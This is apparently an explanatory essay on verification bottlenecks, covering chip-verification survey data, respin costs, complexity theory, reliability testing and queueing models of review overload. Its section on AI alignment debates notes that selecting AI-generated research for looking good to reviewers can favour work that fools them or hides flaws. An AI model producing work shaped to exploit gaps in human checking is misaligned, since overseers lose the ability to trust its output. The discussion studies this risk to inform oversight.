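# Verification bottlenecks: what happens when designs are generated faster than they can be checked

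## How chip design came to be limited by checking

A verification bottleneck occurs when people or machines produce designs faster than anyone can establish that the designs are right. It happens in engineering, laboratory science, mathematics and software, and it has become a practical problem for AI systems that propose designs and plans quickly. A generator is the person, design tool or AI system that produces the candidates. A checker is whatever determines whether a candidate is acceptable, such as a test, a proof tool, a reviewer or a physical trial.

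Chip design has an unusually long record of this problem. Modern chips contain tens to hundreds of billions of transistors, the switches engineers use to build logic, and nobody can rewire a chip once it is made. Companies therefore do much of their checking on descriptions of the chip before making it. Since the 1990s the industry has also tried to compare how much it can check with how much it can design, using shared forecasts and a long series of surveys.

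### From specification to first chips

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip project as a sequence of increasingly concrete descriptions. The first is a specification, which states what the chip must do, how it connects to other parts, and what speed, size and power consumption it has to meet. Architects turn the specification into a plan of the chip's internal units. Designers then write the logic of each unit as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines what each storage element takes in and passes on in each clock cycle. For example, a line of RTL might make a queue store an arriving request on the next clock tick if the queue has room. People have mostly done the work in these stages, though language models now draft RTL as well.

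Software does most of the generating from there. A logic synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of elementary gates and the connections between them. Placement and routing tools then produce the layout, which sets where each gate sits on the silicon and how the wires run. Once the layout passes its last checks, the company tapes out, meaning it sends the layout to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip, and the first chips come back some weeks later.

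Engineers check the design throughout these steps. They simulate the RTL, feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones, and prove some of its properties mathematically. Once a netlist exists, an equivalence checker compares it with the RTL. Other programs check whether signals arrive in time, whether the layout obeys the factory's geometric rules and whether it matches the netlist. Finally, engineers test the first chips in the laboratory. A failure at any point may send the team back to an earlier step.

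The output of an automated step is easier to check because the tool's input specifies exactly what the output must do. A netlist, for example, must compute the same function as the RTL. RTL itself has no such exact specification, so engineers have to compare it with a document written in English and with what the architects intended. They call this comparison functional verification, and it is what the industry's surveys measure.

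Verification generally means checking that a design meets its specification, and validation means checking that the design is what people wanted and works in use. A design can pass one and fail the other. Chip engineers instead draw the line at manufacture, calling the checks before it pre-silicon verification and the checks after it post-silicon validation. The ITRS's industry forecast, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), pointed out that a design may pass even a mathematical proof against an incomplete specification and still misbehave.

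An escape is a defect that passes every check and reaches manufacture or use. When engineers find one in the first chips and cannot work around it, the company corrects the design and manufactures the chips again, which is called a respin. A project achieves first-silicon success if it can go into production with its first chips.

### What a respin costs

The ITRS forecasters put a mask set plus a probe card (the fixture that makes electrical contact with the chips for testing) at about one million dollars in 2001, when design itself routinely cost tens of millions. EEJournal (2011) reported that each spin cost several million dollars and caused a delay of three months or more. For the most advanced factory processes, an article in Semiconductor Engineering now puts the cost of fabrication alone at over $10 million. Harry Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens, wrote in *Why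 First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) that a mask set for a 3-nanometre process costs tens of millions.

Both recent figures come from articles that promote verification tools. They are round numbers for the most expensive processes, so they do not describe the typical respin. Even so, it is clear enough that a leading-edge mask set has gone from a small fraction of the design budget to a sum that a smaller company could not pay twice.

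The delay from a respin can do more damage than its cost. Launch dates for cars, phones and data centres depend on the chips inside them, and Foster judges that at advanced processes one respin can wipe out an entire product cycle. Companies check so heavily before tape-out because a defect that takes an engineer an afternoon to correct in RTL may cost millions of dollars and a season of sales once it is in silicon.

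### The design gap and the verification gap

The chip industry first worried about design. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year while design capability grew by about 20%. At those rates, manufacturing capability would grow 29-fold in ten years and design capability sixfold. Companies would have to hire several times as many designers or leave much of the available silicon without useful logic.

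Four years later the ITRS forecasters still called the cost of design the greatest threat to the industry's progress. Yet their cost model suggested that engineers could cope. They estimated that a reference chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design tools and methods since 1993. They also noted that tool makers had automated synthesis, layout and the generation of factory tests, while verification had lagged behind and become the bottleneck. On the most complex projects, they wrote, verification engineers already outnumbered designers by two or three to one, and verification had become the dominant cost.

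In *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, Foster (2013) told a conference audience that the industry had never felt the effects of the gap that SEMATECH feared. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* gives two reasons. Design automation kept improving, and a market grew up in ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP (intellectual property), so companies could buy or reuse much of a chip. Headcounts fit this explanation. In Siemens' *Part 5*, a post on the 2012 survey, Foster noted that the number of designers on a typical project had hardly changed in five years, although designs had kept growing at the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts roughly every two years.

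Foster thought the verification gap, the difference between how much a team can design and how much it can check in the same time, was more dangerous. He had illustrated it in an earlier talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn’t everybody doing it?*, with three assumed rates: transistor counts double every 18 months, the logic a team can design doubles every two years, and the logic it can verify doubles every two and a half. After ten years at these rates, the chip has about 100 times as many transistors, but the team can design only 32 times as much logic and verify only 16 times as much. He labelled this picture optimistic.

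By 2013 he was arguing that verification effort grows at a "double exponential rate" and that the remedies that had closed the design gap would not be enough. The phrase comes from reasoning like that of the ITRS forecasters. The number of transistors grows exponentially with time, and in the worst case the number of states a chip can be in grows exponentially with the number of transistors. This describes how much there is to check, but measurements are needed to show whether engineers' effort grows at the same rate.

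### Two decades of surveys

Nearly all the measurements come from one family of surveys. Collett International Research ran the first two, in North America, in 2002 and 2004. Aart de Geus, then head of the tool maker Synopsys, cited Collett's findings in *Verification = IP = Verification = IP =* (2004), reporting that 61% of chip designs needed at least one respin and that 71% of those had functional errors. Mentor Graphics, a tool maker that is now part of Siemens, revived the series in 2007 and has repeated it every two years since 2010, with Wilson Research Group running the questionnaire. According to Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, the organisers kept Collett's wording wherever possible so that they could compare results across years.

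The figures below are for IC/ASIC projects, meaning chips with fixed logic. The surveys separately cover FPGAs, whose logic a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, but the participant numbers include both groups. Team sizes are averages of each project's largest headcount. A dash means no figure is quoted.

| Year | Participants | Project time spent in verification | Designers at peak | Verification engineers at peak | First-silicon success |
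|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 401 | 46% | 7.8 | 4.8 | – |
| 2012 | 527 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | – |
| 2014 | 1,886 | 56% | 10.1 | 11.0 | – |
| 2016 | 1,738 | 55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | about 30% |
| 2018 | 1,205 | 53% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,492 | – | – | – | 32% |
| 2022 | 980 | – | – | – | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | – | about 12 | over 14 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 604 | about half | – | – | 5% |

The effort and team figures up to 2016 come from Foster, who leaves the 2010 survey out of much of his analysis because people from unusually advanced projects dominated the answers. The 2018 value comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*. Participant numbers up to 2020 come from Foster (2020), *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, and the 2022 number comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The success rates for 2020 and 2022 come from Flaherty's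 *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Zheng and colleagues quote the 2024 team sizes.

In 2007 the average project had about five verification engineers to eight designers at peak staffing. By 2014 verification engineers outnumbered designers. Their numbers grew by 10.4% a year from 2007 to 2016, against 3.6% for designers. The ratio is much higher in some fields, and Foster remarked in Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, that five verification engineers to one designer is not unusual for processors. Designers also do verification themselves. It took between 46% and 53% of their time in every survey since 2007 for which a figure is available, and about half in 2024.

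None of this resembles a doubly exponential curve. Verification teams even stopped growing for a while. Siemens put the increase from 2007 to its 2020 survey at 143%, which implies about 11.7 engineers per project, almost exactly the 2016 level. The share of project time spent on verification rose by ten percentage points between 2007 and 2012, then fell slightly while designs kept getting bigger. Engineers evidently adopted better methods and checked a shrinking fraction of a rapidly growing number of states. The results held up for more than a decade, with about 30% of projects achieving first-silicon success in 2016 and about a third in 2020.

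First-silicon success then fell to 24% in 2022, 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. Projects also ran late more often. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster said that about two-thirds of projects had historically run behind schedule and that the share had reached 75% in the 2024 survey. In 2026 most projects were still late and verification still took about half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on the training site that Siemens runs for verification engineers. Of the 604 participants, 320 were from IC/ASIC projects and 284 from FPGA projects. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of them were already using AI in verification beyond the pilot stage.

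Verification's share of project time has hardly changed, while outcomes have become much worse. This can happen because the schedule sets the tape-out date, which limits the time available for checking. A team that needs twice as much verification time as it has will still report spending about half the project on it, and will find the bugs it missed in the laboratory. Respins are therefore a better guide than time spent to how much checking a project needed.

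### How far the survey figures can bear weight

The reported fall from 14.4% to 5% in two years is striking, but the 5% comes from a small sample, 16 of 320 respondents. If the 320 were a random draw from the industry, the true share would probably be between roughly 3% and 7%, still well below 14.4%. They were not a simple random draw, however, so who answered matters more than sampling error.

Until 2022 the survey's organisers recruited from industry mailing lists, including the membership of Verification Academy. From 2024 they used a commercial sample provider and screened candidates for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* acknowledges that results from the two periods are therefore not directly comparable. Members of a verification training site probably work on better-checked projects than the average engineer does,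 so the old samples may have overstated the industry's success. The new recruits also include more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear of failures that an engineer working on a single block does not. Both differences would lower reported success even if the chips had not changed.

Siemens' accounts of the 2024 survey differ. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a randomised sample from several purchased industry lists, whereas the later methodology paper describes the sample provider. Some questions in 2024 also had unusually many blank answers, while in 2026 no question was left blank by more than about 10% of participants. The 2024 survey is therefore the weakest, and it is the baseline for the most dramatic comparison.

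The change in recruitment cannot account for the whole decline. The success rate fell from 32% to 24% between 2020 and 2022, when the organisers were still using the old lists, and from 14.4% to 5% between 2024 and 2026, when they were using the new method. Only the drop from 24% to 14.4% spans the change in method. The falls within each period are good evidence of a real decline, but its total size from 2020 to 2026 is much less certain.

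Part of the latest drop could also reflect a shift in the sample toward harder chips, rather than teams doing worse on chips of the same difficulty. A particularly large number of the 2026 participants worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Verification Academy notes that such projects are becoming more common, but that outside evidence does not confirm the exact mix.

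The sponsor also has a commercial interest in the results. Siemens designs the questions and analyses the answers, and it sells verification software, which is easier to sell if verification appears to be in crisis. The manager who called the 2024 figure "astonishing and shocking" was introducing a set of AI verification tools. However, the organisers leave Siemens' customer list out of the sample and have an outside firm run the survey, and for most of the series' life the results were too unremarkable to help sales much. Academic writers who cite the figures, including Zheng and colleagues, take them from the same source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

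In 2025 Foster stressed the inexperience of "system companies", the car makers, cloud operators and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own, though he allowed that established chip makers were struggling too. A year later, in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he argued that the data do not support any single explanation, whether a shortage of engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure or design size. He suggested that the range of things engineers must verify has grown. Chips now combine many processors with software, safety and security requirements and power management, and defects arise where these interact. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes the resulting failure, in which the finished product fails under real operating conditions even though every block is correct, the tests have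 covered what they set out to cover, and the proofs pass.

The reported causes of respins lend this some support. Logic and functional errors remain the most common type of flaw, but Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that their share was steady or falling in the 2024 survey, while errors in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. The survey's organisers warn that a correlation between such trends does not prove that one causes another. That caution is sensible because the survey asks each engineer about one project and cannot control for the difficulty of the chip.

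### The 70% and 80% claims

Articles on chip verification very often open by saying that it takes up 70% of a project's effort. Foster looked for the origin of the figure and reported in Siemens' 2013 series that there was no creditable reference for it. He chose not to ask survey participants directly how much effort they spent on verification, because he thought they had all read the 70% claim so often that they would repeat it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Debug* treats the number as folklore of unknown origin that spread through presentations. In *Back to School and Back to the Embedded Software Challenge*, jasona (2009), a blogger at the tool maker Cadence, remembered a time when every tool vendor had started to cite the figure.

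The surveys put the average share of project time spent on verification between 46% and 57%, depending on the year and the publication. For example, Foster gave 49% for 2007 in his 2013 post and 46% in his later paper. According to *Debug*, 70% is about right for roughly a fifth of the industry, probably those with the most advanced designs. Projects that reuse many previously verified blocks are at the low end of the range.

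People still repeat the claim even though it has been refuted. Zheng and colleagues repeat an estimate that verification takes 60–70% of development cost and schedule. Foster wrote in his 2025 article that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification" and credited the survey data, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the averages he had published himself.

The 80% version has no known origin either. The 2001 ITRS roadmap gives an 80% figure, but it is for software's share of the cost of developing embedded systems (computers built into other products), not for verification. In the survey data, only a minority of projects spend more than 80% of their time on verification.

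Part of the confusion may come from mixing up project time, engineering effort and cost. The surveys' own headcounts give a higher figure for effort than for time. In 2024 a typical team at its peak had about 14 verification engineers and 12 designers who spent half their time on verification, so verification took the equivalent of 20 of 26 engineers, or 77%. The same calculation gives 67% for 2007 and 75% for 2016. These figures overstate the share for a whole project, because they use peak headcounts and verification teams may be at full strength for only part of the schedule. But a manager who counted engineers in the busiest month would get something close to 70%, even though verification takes up about half of project time.

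## Why checking a design can cost more than producing it

Verification takes about half of a chip project, and at peak staffing more engineers verify than design. The effort depends mainly on what the checker has to show. Showing that a design does the right thing once is usually easy, just as anyone can tell whether a phone works even though very few people can build one. Showing that a design never does the wrong thing is harder, because the checker has to account for every input it could receive.

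### Counting inputs and states

A 64-bit multiplier is a small part of a modern processor, and an engineer can describe one in a single line of RTL. Its two inputs are 64 bits each, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible input pairs. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, which is roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

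The multiplier's output depends only on its two inputs, but most of a chip also has memory, so its behaviour depends on stored data as well as new inputs. In *The Trust Problem*, Reddi and Tschand conservatively estimate that a simple 32-bit processor with 32 registers and one kilobyte of cache stores 10,000 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the processor has about 2^10,000 possible states, a number with about 3,000 digits. A tester checking a billion states a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 2^88 of them.

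Such counts exaggerate the difficulty. A processor can never reach many of its conceivable states, and many of the others differ only in data that doesn't affect the control logic. Engineers also steer random tests towards the cases most likely to cause trouble, and a mathematical proof can cover all inputs without trying each one. But tests alone cover only a tiny sample of the possible cases, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers for certain divisions because of a fault in a lookup table. Reddi and Tschand note that the usual coverage measures had not pointed to those operands, since nobody knew they were special, and that the fault cost Intel $475 million.

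### Answers that come with evidence

Some problems have answers that are very easy to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses factoring as his example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and reveals only the product, nobody has a practical way to recover the primes. Anyone who is given the primes can multiply them and compare the result in a split second. Similarly, a logic formula with 300 true-or-false variables has 2^300 possible settings. Finding one that makes the formula true may take a very long search, but checking a proposed setting takes little longer than reading the formula. A fully written-out proof is also easy to check, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

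Questions of this kind belong to a class called NP, the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that is short and quick to check. Here "short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. For example, "Can this formula be made true?" is in NP, and a setting of the variables that makes the formula true is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions take far longer to answer than their certificates take to check. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a certificate.

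NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the P ≠ NP conjecture, which people often cite as evidence that checking is easier than producing, is weaker evidence than it looks. The conjecture does not establish how many practical problems are in NP.

The question a verification engineer must answer usually belongs to a different class, co-NP, in which every "no" has a short certificate. For example, a single pair of inputs that gives the wrong product proves that a multiplier is faulty, and anyone can confirm the failure with one multiplication, but no single pair can prove that the multiplier is correct for all inputs. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP are different classes. If they are right, some correct circuits will have only extremely long proofs of correctness, whatever method of proof engineers use.

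Memory makes a design even harder to check, because a fault may take a long time to appear. If a chip's 64-bit counter goes up a billion times a second, a fault that appears only when the counter overflows will take 584 years to show up, unless the tester knows to start the counter near its limit.

When engineers report a bug, they attach the input that triggers it, and a colleague can rerun the case in minutes. They have nothing comparable to attach to a report that a design has no bugs.

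The worst case for circuits in general need not apply to a particular circuit, and designers usually choose a structure because they can see why it works. The generator can sometimes deliver those reasons with the design as a certificate that a simple program can check. This moves some of the work from the checker to the generator, and the total usually falls because the generator already has the reasons that the checker would otherwise have to rediscover. Cook observes that people tend to assume checking a design takes as much work as producing it because they picture the checker retracing the producer's steps. Without a certificate, the checker often has to do roughly that.

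### What testing without a failure can show

Engineers who cannot test everything can use statistics to estimate how often a design will fail. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours of testing is e^(−λn). This chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years.

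The same rule applies to individual inputs. If a multiplier passes a billion random tests a second for a year, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one pair of inputs in 10^16. There are so many possible pairs that about 3 × 10^22 of them could still fail. A chip that multiplied random numbers at the same speed could produce up to three wrong answers a year, and a company might sell a million of these chips.

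Butler and Finelli applied this to systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the example above. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies in parallel would cut this to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten. Even then, engineers would have seen only one failure on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

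They also examined several ways around the limit, such as speeding up the tests, which helps if the system rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is only 16 days. A flight control system, however, receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Systems that rarely receive input also tend to do more computing for each one, and checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

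Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the last bugs are so rare that the expected time to find the final one alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years across the six programs.

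Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, shared failures should be extremely rare. But Butler and Finelli note that the true rate of shared failures could be hundreds of times higher, say one in ten million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably still not reveal any. So the assumption of independence needs as much testing as the system itself. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and shared failures were much more common than independence would predict.

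Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to accept weaker reliability requirements or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option. Their argument is convincing about testing, but it does not rule out other grounds for confidence, such as a proof or a design simple enough to understand completely. It also implies a problem for fast generators that Butler and Finelli did not discuss. Hours of failure-free testing count only for the version tested, so strictly speaking, a repaired or regenerated design starts again from zero unless someone can show that the change does not matter.

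### Knowing the right answer

Every calculation so far has assumed that the tester can recognise a wrong answer. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Finding an oracle is trivial for an adder, because the tester can do the sum another way. But to test a processor, someone has to know what it should do when two cores write to the same address while a network card is reading it, and the specification may not define this.

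Reddi and Tschand point out that specifications written in ordinary language are ambiguous, so engineers read them differently. When a chip does something unexpected, the fault may lie in the hardware, the engineer's reading or the document. They give the example of AMD's Bulldozer processors, which led to a false-advertising case that AMD paid to settle. The dispute was over what counts as a "core", which simulation could not have resolved. Specifications also leave things out. Processors vulnerable to Meltdown and Spectre worked as their designers intended, but the designers had not accounted for attackers inferring secret data from the timing of the processor's operations.

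Writing the requirement in a formal language removes the ambiguity, but the engineer can still write down the wrong thing. For example, Reddi and Tschand translate the requirement that a queue should never overflow into a formal property. It requires that whenever the queue is full and a write arrives, the number of stored entries equals the queue's capacity. A faulty queue could accept the write, overwrite an entry that is still waiting, and leave the count unchanged. This queue would lose data but still satisfy the property, so a tool could prove the property for every possible input without finding the fault.

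Engineers verifying a chip most often get the right answers from a reference model, a trusted, simpler version of the design. Someone has to write this model, and it has its own bugs. When the model and the design disagree, an engineer has to find out which one is wrong. Checking this way means producing the design again, at least in outline, and then investigating the differences, which is one of the main reasons verification can cost more than design.

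### Is checking easier in general?

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. Many of them hope to have AI systems do research that people then evaluate, which depends on people being able to tell good work from bad with much less effort than doing it would take.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) disputed the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify the ambitious plans an advanced AI might propose. He thought that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When readers asked for examples, he replied that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important paper without being able to write one. Software is easier to judge than to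 write if the judge can run it, ask for explanations and require good tests. It is also easier to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than to invent the theory, and easier to confirm that a graphics chip is good than to build one.

The last example seems to conflict with the industry's surveys, largely because Christiano is making a different comparison. He imagines someone who can run experiments on a finished chip, and he counts the whole manufacturing process as part of the work of building it. The engineers in the surveys have to find faults before a chip exists, and their work includes helping to track down and remove them. Christiano thought his claim almost certainly held for evaluating a design and a manufacturing process too, though he said he had less first-hand experience there. For finding the last bugs in RTL, the headcounts suggest that checking takes more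 work than designing.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, also argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. His examples include NP problems, sports spectators who can see who is winning but could never play at that level, and companies that spend much less effort evaluating staff than the staff spend working. In academic research, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews together take about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

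That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong if they share a blind spot. Leike acknowledges exceptions to his principle. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also doubts that the principle holds for code that a reviewer is afraid to run, because rewriting the code might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

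John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general claim that checking something is easier than producing it. His simplest counterexample comes from the theory of computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

The usual reply is that people who delegate work do not have to judge every possible program. They can reject any program that will not obviously stop, or demand a proof that it will. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a pile is so close to six inches that it is hard to measure, the customer can ask for a taller one. This is a good answer when there are other candidates and rejecting one takes little effort. It amounts to asking for a certificate, and it works to the extent that generators can supply one.

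Wentworth responded that checking becomes hard when the checker has to rule out every flaw, especially if someone is trying to hide one. He argued that reviewers find papers easier to review than to write because nobody expects them to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would think themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write a paper either. That seems right, so the comparison has to hold the producer and the checker to the same standard. A designer may well produce a correct chip on the first attempt, but the company still has to find out whether it is correct, and most of the expense is in doing that.

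Christiano's other reply was that a hidden flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Leike made the same argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding bugs in a large code base, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. In the terms used above, the second model supplies a certificate for "no". This helps, but if the critic finds nothing, the design may still be flawed. How much reassurance the reviewer can take from the result depends on how good the critic is at finding the flaws that matter, which somebody has to measure separately.

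The objection is more serious when the work has been shaped to please the checker. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to automate alignment research, argued that selecting for research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects for research that fools them. This can happen even if the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it produces enough candidates and people keep the ones that pass, the designs they keep will include more and more that exploit gaps in the check.

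In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) put more weight on not knowing what to look for. He believes that most of the goods in his house, from the refrigerator to the desk chair, are worse than they need to be in ways he did not notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers cannot see. In the discussion that followed, he gave more technical examples. If 100 workers each build one part of a product that can be tried only once, and the product fails, finding out whose part was at fault may take a large investigation. A client who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor could in principle verify it formally, but Wentworth thinks stating exactly what the code should do takes as much work as writing it.

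Critics answered that unnoticed faults in a refrigerator show only that checking is imperfect. To show that checking is harder than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that a buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than notice the faults in this one. This is a fair objection to the essay's examples, but he did not need to refute it. He replied that he was not claiming that all important properties are hard to check. One essential property that is hard to check is enough to block safe delegation, and it becomes the bottleneck because people can easily delegate everything else. Chip design has developed in much the same way, with tools taking over synthesis and layout and leaving the functional correctness of RTL as the bottleneck.

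Each side is therefore right about some tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples on the optimistic side. One is solving a Sudoku, and the other is writing the code for a site like Instagram, which takes a team years although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The Sudoku fits completely, because a quick check of the rows, columns and boxes shows whether the solution is right. The website fits only in part, because a visitor can see that photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Checking takes much less effort than producing when the evidence is easy to see, or when a mistake does little harm and the customer can try again. It is likely to take more effort when the claim covers every possible input, when nobody has written down exactly what is wanted, or when the work must be right the first time. A chip about to go to tape-out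 usually meets all three conditions.

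## What happens to a project when checking is the slowest step

Suppose a company spends 20 weeks designing a small chip and 20 weeks checking it, which is close to the split in industry surveys. If it buys a tool that designs ten times faster, design takes two weeks and the whole project takes 22 instead of 40, making it about 1.8 times faster. If the tool produced designs instantly, the project would still take 20 weeks.

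This is an application of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 in an argument about parallel computers. If checking takes a share v of the project and design becomes k times faster, the project becomes 1/(v + (1 − v)/k) times faster. The gain never exceeds 1/v, which is 2 when checking takes half the time and 1.43 when it takes 70%. As design speeds up, faster checking saves a larger share of the remaining time. If checking takes half of a 40-week project, a tool that halves checking time shortens the project by a quarter, to 30 weeks. Once design is instant, the project takes 20 weeks, and the same tool cuts it in half, to 10.

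The limit of 2 is optimistic for most projects, because the formula assumes that checking starts only when design ends. If engineers begin checking five weeks after design starts, the same project takes 25 weeks, and instant design saves at most five weeks. The formula also assumes that the design tool doesn't change the checking time, but a tool that produces poor designs lengthens it, and one that delivers certificates may shorten it.

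If a company uses a fast generator to design more instead of finishing sooner, it soon has a queue of designs waiting for a checker, because checking grows with the amount of design. The standard reply to Amdahl in computer science, which John Gustafson published in 1988, is that people with faster computers usually tackle bigger problems, so the part that no one can speed up matters less. That reply doesn't apply to checking, because it depends on the slow part staying about the same size as the problem grows.

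### Designs in a queue

Two rates determine how such a queue behaves. The arrival rate is the number of designs that reach the checkers each week, and the checking rate is the number they can check in a week without idle time. Under Little's law, the average number of designs in the system in the long run equals the arrival rate times the average time each design spends there. If eight designs arrive each week and an average of four are in the system, each spends half a week there on average.

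In the simplest model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, designs arrive at random, checking times also vary randomly, and one team takes the designs one by one. The average time a design spends in the system, including the check itself, is 1/(checking rate − arrival rate). Suppose the team can check ten designs a week:

| Arrivals a week | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
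|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | grows without limit | grows by 2 a week |

Raising arrivals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a week, makes the delay four times as long. The team loses time whenever the queue is empty, and it has little spare capacity to catch up when designs arrive in a bunch. At 12 arrivals a week the team never catches up. After half a year, 52 designs are waiting, and a new arrival waits more than five weeks.

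These are long-run averages, and a queue running close to capacity can take years to reach them, so a short project may never have the full delay. Steadier arrivals also shorten the wait. A short schedule and steadier arrivals don't help once designs arrive faster than they can be checked.

Designs that fail a check usually come back. If designers correct and resubmit a quarter of all checked designs, then eight new designs a week produce 8/(1 − 0.25), or about 10.7, checks a week. The team can do only ten, so the backlog grows even though fewer than ten new designs arrive each week. The team can keep up with at most 7.5 new designs a week. If half of the checked designs come back, the limit drops to five. Cutting that share from a half to a quarter would therefore help this team as much as raising its capacity from 10 checks a week to 15.

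### Delay, discard or add checkers

When 12 designs arrive each week and the team can check only 10, the project can let the extra designs wait, discard some, add checkers or check each design less carefully.

Waiting makes sense if the surge is temporary, though the backlog lasts longer than the surge. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), an analysis of how institutions can limit the load on reviewers, cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. An office that had been working at 80% of capacity would need almost six months to clear the backlog from such a month if applications then returned to normal.

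A project that discards the designs it cannot check loses only the effort of producing them, which is small when software does the designing. The team still checks ten designs a week, whether or not two others are waiting. The project even gains if the team can identify the weakest designs and discard those. A company can also set its own generator to produce fewer designs. Institutions that have to accept work from anyone find it harder to limit what they receive, although Naito notes that one large preprint server limited each author to two submissions a month in 2026.

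Adding checkers works if the extra load is steady, but it only delays overload if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that when load grows by 30% a year and review capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

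The arithmetic is right, but Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. Overload occurs only if load grows faster than capacity for long enough to use up the slack, and if both grow by the same percentage, it never happens. Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, a person is accountable for errors and no mechanical check can settle whether the work is correct. A chip company controls its own generator and can check much of its work by machine, so it has ways to avoid overload that a patent office lacks.

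### How cutting corners multiplies escapes

The remaining option is to spend less time on each design. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a formula for the effect. If a reviewer spends r hours on an item, the chance that a defect gets through is p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr), where p0 is the chance of a defect with no review, p∞ is the chance of one that no amount of review would catch, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Each additional hour of review therefore reduces the chance of a missed defect by less than the hour before.

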